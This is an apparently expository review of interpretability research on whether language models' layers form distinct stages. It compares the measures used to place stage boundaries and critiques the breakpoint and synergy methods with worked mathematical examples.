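| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jacobian lens | 0.38 | 0.92 | By eye |
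| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Blended country names | 0.21 to 0.42 | – | By eye |
| Wendler and colleagues | Llama-2, 80 layers | Logit lens on translations | 0.5 | 0.88 | By eye |
| Lad and colleagues | 16 models | Logit lens and prediction neurons | – | 0.5 | By eye |
| Cheng and colleagues | Four 32-layer models | Peak in intrinsic dimension | 0.2 | 0.6 | Curvature rule |
| Westerhoff and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Deleting and repeating blocks | 0.17 | 0.69 | By eye |
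| Ng | Qwen3.5-27B | Similarity of sentences in two languages | 0.08 to 0.16 | 0.86 | By eye |
| Koishekenov and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B | Angle between neighbouring layers | 0.44 | 0.69 | Bend-finding algorithm |
| Lombardo and colleagues | Eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models | Directions used by a tuned lens | 0.20 | 0.79 | Farthest point from a line |

The measures place the early boundary anywhere from the first layer to the middle of the stack, and the late boundary anywhere from the middle to the last two layers. But comparisons between different models are weak evidence that the measures disagree, because the models also differ in depth, training data and position embeddings, any of which could move a boundary.

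Comparing rows for the same model is a better test. In Llama-2-7B, two measures of word assembly differ by at least 0.2 in depth. The two measures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 agree more closely. The early boundaries for Llama 3 8B are only one layer apart, but one is based on the length of a single vector and the other on the similarity of translations, so the match could be a coincidence.

Researchers can also label the same change differently. Wendler and colleagues and Lad and colleagues both found that logit lens readings stay vague until about halfway through the model. Wendler's group treats the change at that point as the end of input processing, while Lad's group treats it as the start of turning features into predictions.

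### One model with several boundaries

The measures could disagree even about a model with completely distinct stages. For example, a 40-layer model of this kind might convert its input in layers 1 to 4, work out the answer in layers 5 to 20, change nothing in layers 21 to 30, and turn the answer into a word in layers 31 to 40.

| Measure | What it tracks | Where it would show a change |
|---|---|---|
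| Logit lens | Closeness to the output | After layer 30 |
| CKA | How stable the arrangement of texts is | A uniform block between layers 20 and 30 |
| Cross-language comparison | Dependence on the language | After layers 4 and 30 |
| Deletion | How much later layers depend on each layer | After layers 20 and 30 |

All four results would be correct. The middle stage would be 26 layers long if defined by language, but only 10 if defined by stable geometry. The measures can therefore disagree without refuting the stage hypothesis, but the length of the middle stage depends on which property defines it.

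### Choosing layers to fine-tune

Shao and colleagues divide the stack into conceptualization, reasoning and textualization layers. They gave two models logic and maths questions in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi, and compared the hidden states at the last position of the prompt. The hidden states for a question and its translation grew more alike in the early layers, stayed alike in the middle and moved apart near the output. Those for different questions in the same language showed roughly the opposite pattern. This is better evidence for a shared format than Ng's four sentences, because the researchers averaged over 1,000 random draws and the questions in each dataset are similar in form and subject.

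To find the early boundary, they take the similarity g(k) between translations at layer k and compute its second difference, which measures how the curve bends:

Δ²g(k) = g(k+1) − 2g(k) + g(k−1)

The boundary is the first layer where the second difference of the similarities changes sign. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the similarities between English and Chinese versions of one set of logic puzzles begin 0.582, 0.640, 0.745 and 0.772. The second differences begin 0.047 and −0.078, so the boundary is at layer 2.

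But a sign change of this kind marks where a rise is steepest, so it falls in the middle of a transition, not at its end. The similarity keeps rising until layer 12, where it reaches 0.851. In the values Shao and colleagues print for this example, the second difference changes sign 19 times, often because of very small fluctuations. The rule yields a single boundary only because it stops at the first sign change.

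The cosine similarity between the hidden states of neighbouring layers determines the late boundary. Consecutive layers with a similarity above 0.94 count as "idle" reasoning layers, and textualization begins where the similarity drops below 0.94 again. On the logic puzzles, this makes layers 20 to 29 idle and leaves only the last two layers for textualization.

Their own cross-language values suggest an earlier start. The similarity between the English and Chinese versions falls from 0.813 at layer 23 to 0.629 at layer 29, and then to 0.357 at the last layer. About 40% of the separation by language happens in layers that count as idle under the threshold. Because the residual stream grows with depth, a high similarity doesn't show that a layer is idle. In Qwen2, most datasets had no layers above the threshold, so the rule gives no late boundary for them, but the researchers still put it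 at layer 26 of 28.

To decide which stage to train, they rounded the weights of one stage at a time to four bits and measured how much accuracy fell. They also tested rounding every stage except one. By these tests, Llama depended most on the active reasoning layers for logic questions. On GSM8K, rounding the active reasoning layers reduced accuracy the most, but leaving the first two layers unrounded preserved the most accuracy. The differences were often no larger than the variation between runs, and the stages ranged from 2 to 23 layers, so their sizes alone could have affected the results.

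Training only the selected layers gave higher average accuracy than training every layer in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, and took 11.4% less time on average. Llama reached 73.96% on GSM8K with only its first two layers trained, compared with 67.76% with all 32 trained. But every method tried on Qwen2 lowered its accuracy on GSM8K.

These results show that the choice of layers matters, but they are weak evidence for the exact boundaries. A block that started or ended two layers away might have worked just as well. When Koishekenov and colleagues shifted the looped block in OLMo, it worked just as well on most tasks.

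### Three phases in the tuned lens

Lombardo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Recall that each lens multiplies the hidden state by a matrix A(l). We can write this matrix as I + C(l), where I is the identity and C(l) is the lens's correction. The researchers found the directions in the hidden state to which C(l) responds most strongly, kept the top 5%, 10% or 15%, and compared them with the corresponding directions at the next layer:

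score(l) = average of cos θ

The angles θ are the principal angles between the two sets of directions. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one set and any in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already used. For example, a floor and a wall share the line where they meet but are otherwise perpendicular. The cosines of their principal angles are 1 and 0, so their score is 0.5.

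In all eight models, the score rose in the early layers, stayed high through the middle and fell near the output. On average, the three phases took up 19.8%, 59.0% and 21.2% of the layers. Lombardo and colleagues propose that the model first writes several candidates for the next token into the residual stream, then raises one above the others, and finally moves it into directions that the unembedding can read.

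Some of the other measurements change along with the phases. The number of directions the hidden states occupy peaks near the first boundary. In the last phase, the layers' updates grow up to ten times as large, and the share of positions where the logit lens ranks the model's final token first rises from at most about 10% to between 30% and 50%. But the tuned lens's accuracy rises steadily through all three phases in every model, which fits iterative refinement. The directions that carry the prediction may change in phases while the prediction itself improves smoothly.

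Part of the fall in similarity between neighbouring lenses near the output would occur in any stack of layers, because lenses there have fewer layers in common to approximate. In a 64-layer model, the lens after layer 10 approximates the next 54 layers, and the lens after layer 11 approximates 53 of the same ones. The lens after layer 62 approximates two layers, and the lens after layer 63 approximates only one. The early rise in similarity is more informative, because this effect alone would make neighbouring lenses most alike near the input.

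### Finding breakpoints in a smooth curve

Lombardo and colleagues place the boundaries by smoothing the curve of scores and splitting it at the middle layer. In each half, they draw a straight line between the curve's endpoints and choose the layer where the curve is farthest from the line. This method always puts one boundary in each half, yet they count that result as confirmation.

It would also find three phases in a curve that has none. Let x be relative depth, and suppose the score is

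s(x) = 1 − |2x − 1|³

This curve rises smoothly from 0 to 1 at half depth and falls smoothly back to 0. In the first half, the straight line is 2x, and the gap between the curve and the line is

1 − (1 − 2x)³ − 2x

The gap is largest where 3(1 − 2x)² = 1, which puts one boundary at x = 0.21 and, by symmetry, the other at 0.79. The method therefore divides this smooth curve into phases of 21%, 58% and 21%, almost exactly the averages for the eight models.

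Fitting straight segments has the same problem. The curve y = x² bends by the same amount everywhere between 0 and 1. One straight line explains 93.8% of its variance. Two segments joined at 0.5 fit much better, explaining 99.6%, even though nothing special happens at that point. Any smooth curve that isn't straight will yield breakpoints like this, because two lines can follow a bend more closely than one.

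Lombardo and colleagues also fitted several families of single-peaked curves to the scores, and most fitted well. This supports the claim that the scores rise and fall only once. But one of these families includes both gentle hills and steep-sided plateaus, so a good fit doesn't show whether the sides are steep. The boundaries also barely moved when the researchers kept a different share of the lens's directions. That makes the procedure reliable, but it would be equally reliable if the scores rose and fell smoothly.

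A better approach is to estimate how wide the change is. One could fit a curve such as

y(l) = a + b / (1 + exp(−(l − c)/w))

where c is the depth of the change and w sets its width. Going from 10% to 90% of the change takes about 4.4w layers. In a 40-layer model, w = 0.5 would mean a change over about two layers, which would count as a phase boundary, while w = 5 would mean a change over 22 layers, more than half the stack.

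One could also leave some layers out of the fit and test whether a broken line predicts them better than a smooth curve with the same number of adjustable values. The same rule should be run on a simulated stack without stages to see what boundaries it finds. Both comparisons should use unsmoothed data. The smoothing that Lombardo and colleagues apply spreads most of a jump between two neighbouring layers across about four layers, so it can hide a narrow change that would support a real boundary.

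### A fixed number of layers or a fixed fraction?

If encoding only has to convert words into an internal format, it might take the same number of layers in a deep model as in a shallow one. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the number is roughly constant. For every layer added, the first boundary moved by 0.11 layers in Qwen2.5 models and 0.26 in OLMo 2 models. From this they infer that deeper models mostly use their extra layers to choose between candidates.

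The evidence that the boundary stays at a fixed layer number is good for Qwen2.5 but poor for OLMo 2. A boundary at a fixed fraction of the depth, for example a quarter of the way up, moves by 0.25 layers for every layer added. The OLMo 2 figure is about what a fixed fraction would produce, while the Qwen2.5 figure is closer to what a fixed layer number would produce.

The last phase grew by only 0.11 layers per added layer in OLMo 2 and not at all in Qwen2.5. If it took up a fixed 21% of the stack, it would grow by 0.21 layers for each layer added. So the number of layers near the output seems more stable than the number near the input. But these estimates come from only eight models across the two families, and models of different depths also differ in width.

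Csordás and colleagues compared two Qwen models and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. Both results may be right, because Csordás and colleagues fitted maps that cover the whole hidden state, whereas Lombardo and colleagues examine only the directions that most affect a lens's output. In a deeper model, most of the hidden state could develop over proportionally more layers, while the parts closest to the output develop over the same number of layers as before.

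### A synergistic core

Another group of measures examines how attention heads vary together. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measure synergy, which is information that two sources provide only in combination. They split the information that sources X₁ and X₂ carry about a target Y into four parts:

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

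Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent coin flips and Y records whether they match. Neither flip alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it, so all the information is synergistic. If X₁, X₂ and Y are instead all copies of one flip, X₁ and X₂ each determine Y on their own, so all the information is redundant.

The researchers recorded the length of each attention head's output at each of 100 generated tokens. For every pair of heads, they measured how much synergistic and redundant information persisted from one token to the next, then ranked the heads by the difference between the two. In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, synergy was highest in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern when the researchers used its experts (alternative MLPs within a layer) instead of heads.

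Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered accuracy on MATH much more than adding noise to the most redundant heads or to random ones. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reinforcement learning also worked better when it updated the more synergistic half of the heads. In ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

Since the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, these experiments may show only that the middle heads matter. A better control would be to compare heads with high and low synergy from the same layers. The curves also don't provide a boundary to add to the table. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues rescaled each model's ranks to run from 0 to 1, which makes the models easier to compare but hides how large the differences between layers are.

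Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied the same kind of analysis to Qwen3-8B while it solved ten GSM8K problems. Synergistic heads were again concentrated in the middle layers. When the researchers analysed the MLPs alone, the profile changed gradually with depth, and a more distinct middle region appeared only when they added the attention outputs. So even within one model and one kind of measure, the sharpness of the boundary depends on which components the researchers include.

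Both papers also calculate redundancy in a way that can make unrelated heads look synergistic. They define it as the amount of information that the less informative source provides about the target. Let X₁ and X₂ again be independent coin flips, and let the target Y list both results. Each flip provides one bit about Y, so the redundancy is one bit, even though the flips share no information. Together they provide two bits, and the remaining bit counts as synergy, although each result in Y depends on only one flip.

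The score for persistence over time has a similar flaw. For two unrelated sources that each repeat their own previous value, Zhang and colleagues' formulas give two bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy. Heads in the middle layers may therefore score highly because they do separate jobs, which would suggest specialisation more than integration.

Zhang and colleagues' test of abstract patterns is better evidence of a shared format. They wrote sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which share the ABBA pattern but no words. In the middle layers, the hidden states for the two vocabularies were more similar, as measured by CKA, and probes trained on one vocabulary were more accurate at classifying the patterns in the other. Word identity became harder to decode at similar depths.

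Zhang and colleagues also found that intrinsic dimension fell in the middle layers, at roughly the depths where Cheng and colleagues found a peak. The difference may come from the estimator or the data, since Zhang and colleagues compared successive steps in solving a few maths problems instead of unrelated passages.

### How the division develops in training

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also examined saved versions of Pythia-1B from different points in its training. At first, synergy had no clear relation to depth. The peak in the middle formed gradually, as did the valley in entropy and the peak in intrinsic dimension that other researchers tracked through training. The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce these patterns. One would have to apply the same rule to every saved version to find out whether a boundary moves after it forms.

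An artificial language makes it easier to see why a division might develop. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models on sentences from a random grammar. The grammar has eight possible symbols at each level, and each symbol expands into two or three symbols at the level below. Three expansions produce a sentence of 8 to 27 tokens. The model sees every token except the last, which it has to predict.

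The sentences are ambiguous because group sizes vary. Three neighbouring tokens may form one group, or the first may end one group and the other two form the next. The inside–outside algorithm is the best way to resolve this ambiguity. Its inside pass builds possible groups from the tokens upward, and its outside pass uses the rest of the sentence to rule out wrong groups and predict the missing token.

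Because Parley controls the grammar, he can calculate the error that each strategy should produce. With v symbols, and a fraction f of all possible groups permitted by the grammar, a model that uses only the previous two tokens should have an error of about

ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2

With v = 8 and f = 1/4, this is 1.21, equivalent to choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens. Once a model can tell real groups of three from accidental ones, the second term disappears and the error falls to ln 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens. The models' errors levelled off near both values during training, then fell further as the models learned to use more of the sentence.

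Early in training, only the first few layers improved the prediction of the missing token. Later, the models developed a division near half depth. From about the middle layer onward, probes could read the most abstract symbol tested, and the second half of the layers gradually improved the prediction. This happened in models with 6 and 12 layers, so the boundary in these models stayed at a fixed fraction of the depth.

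The division may be a response to ambiguity. When every group in the training sentences had exactly three symbols, a three-layer model completed one step of the prediction in each layer and had no separate second half. But Parley compares this model with deeper ones trained on ambiguous sentences, so the difference in depth may also have contributed. Three-layer models never reached the best possible error on the ambiguous sentences.

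The results are hard to extend to ordinary language models. The grammar has only eight words, and Parley trained the models to predict only the last token of a sentence, whereas an ordinary model predicts a token at every position. The models encode a sentence's grammatical structure, but with only one language, they have nothing to translate into a shared format. The experiment shows that training can create an encoder and a decoder within one stack, but it does not show that the middle layers of Llama or Claude developed for the same reason.

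### Which depths reveal errors

For some practical purposes, one can compare depths without defining stages. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes a detector that picks the answer most likely to be correct from several candidates. It reads the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B as the model processes the question with each candidate. One part of the detector tracks how the hidden states change across all the layers, and two other parts read the states themselves at six selected layers.

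On reasoning benchmarks, the detector chose the correct answer 75.6% of the time when it read six layers from the middle third of the stack. Accuracy was 69.5% with late layers and 63.7% with early ones. Reading all 32 layers gave 74.0%, so adding the outer layers didn't help. The early layers seem to contribute almost nothing, because the part of the detector that follows changes scored nearly as well by itself (63.1%) after training on one of the benchmarks.

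The best depth for detecting factual errors was less clear. The detector was most accurate on them, at 63.7%, when it read all the layers. But a simple classifier trained on one layer at a time detected them best at layers 12 to 16, or relative depths of about 0.4 to 0.5. The middle layers may therefore contain the clearest single signal for facts, with other layers adding information that they lack.

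The split between reasoning and facts is also imperfect, since some of the reasoning benchmarks, such as MMLU, test a lot of knowledge. The detector only chooses among answers that the benchmark supplies, so it may be able to recognise an error at a different depth from where a model would make one.
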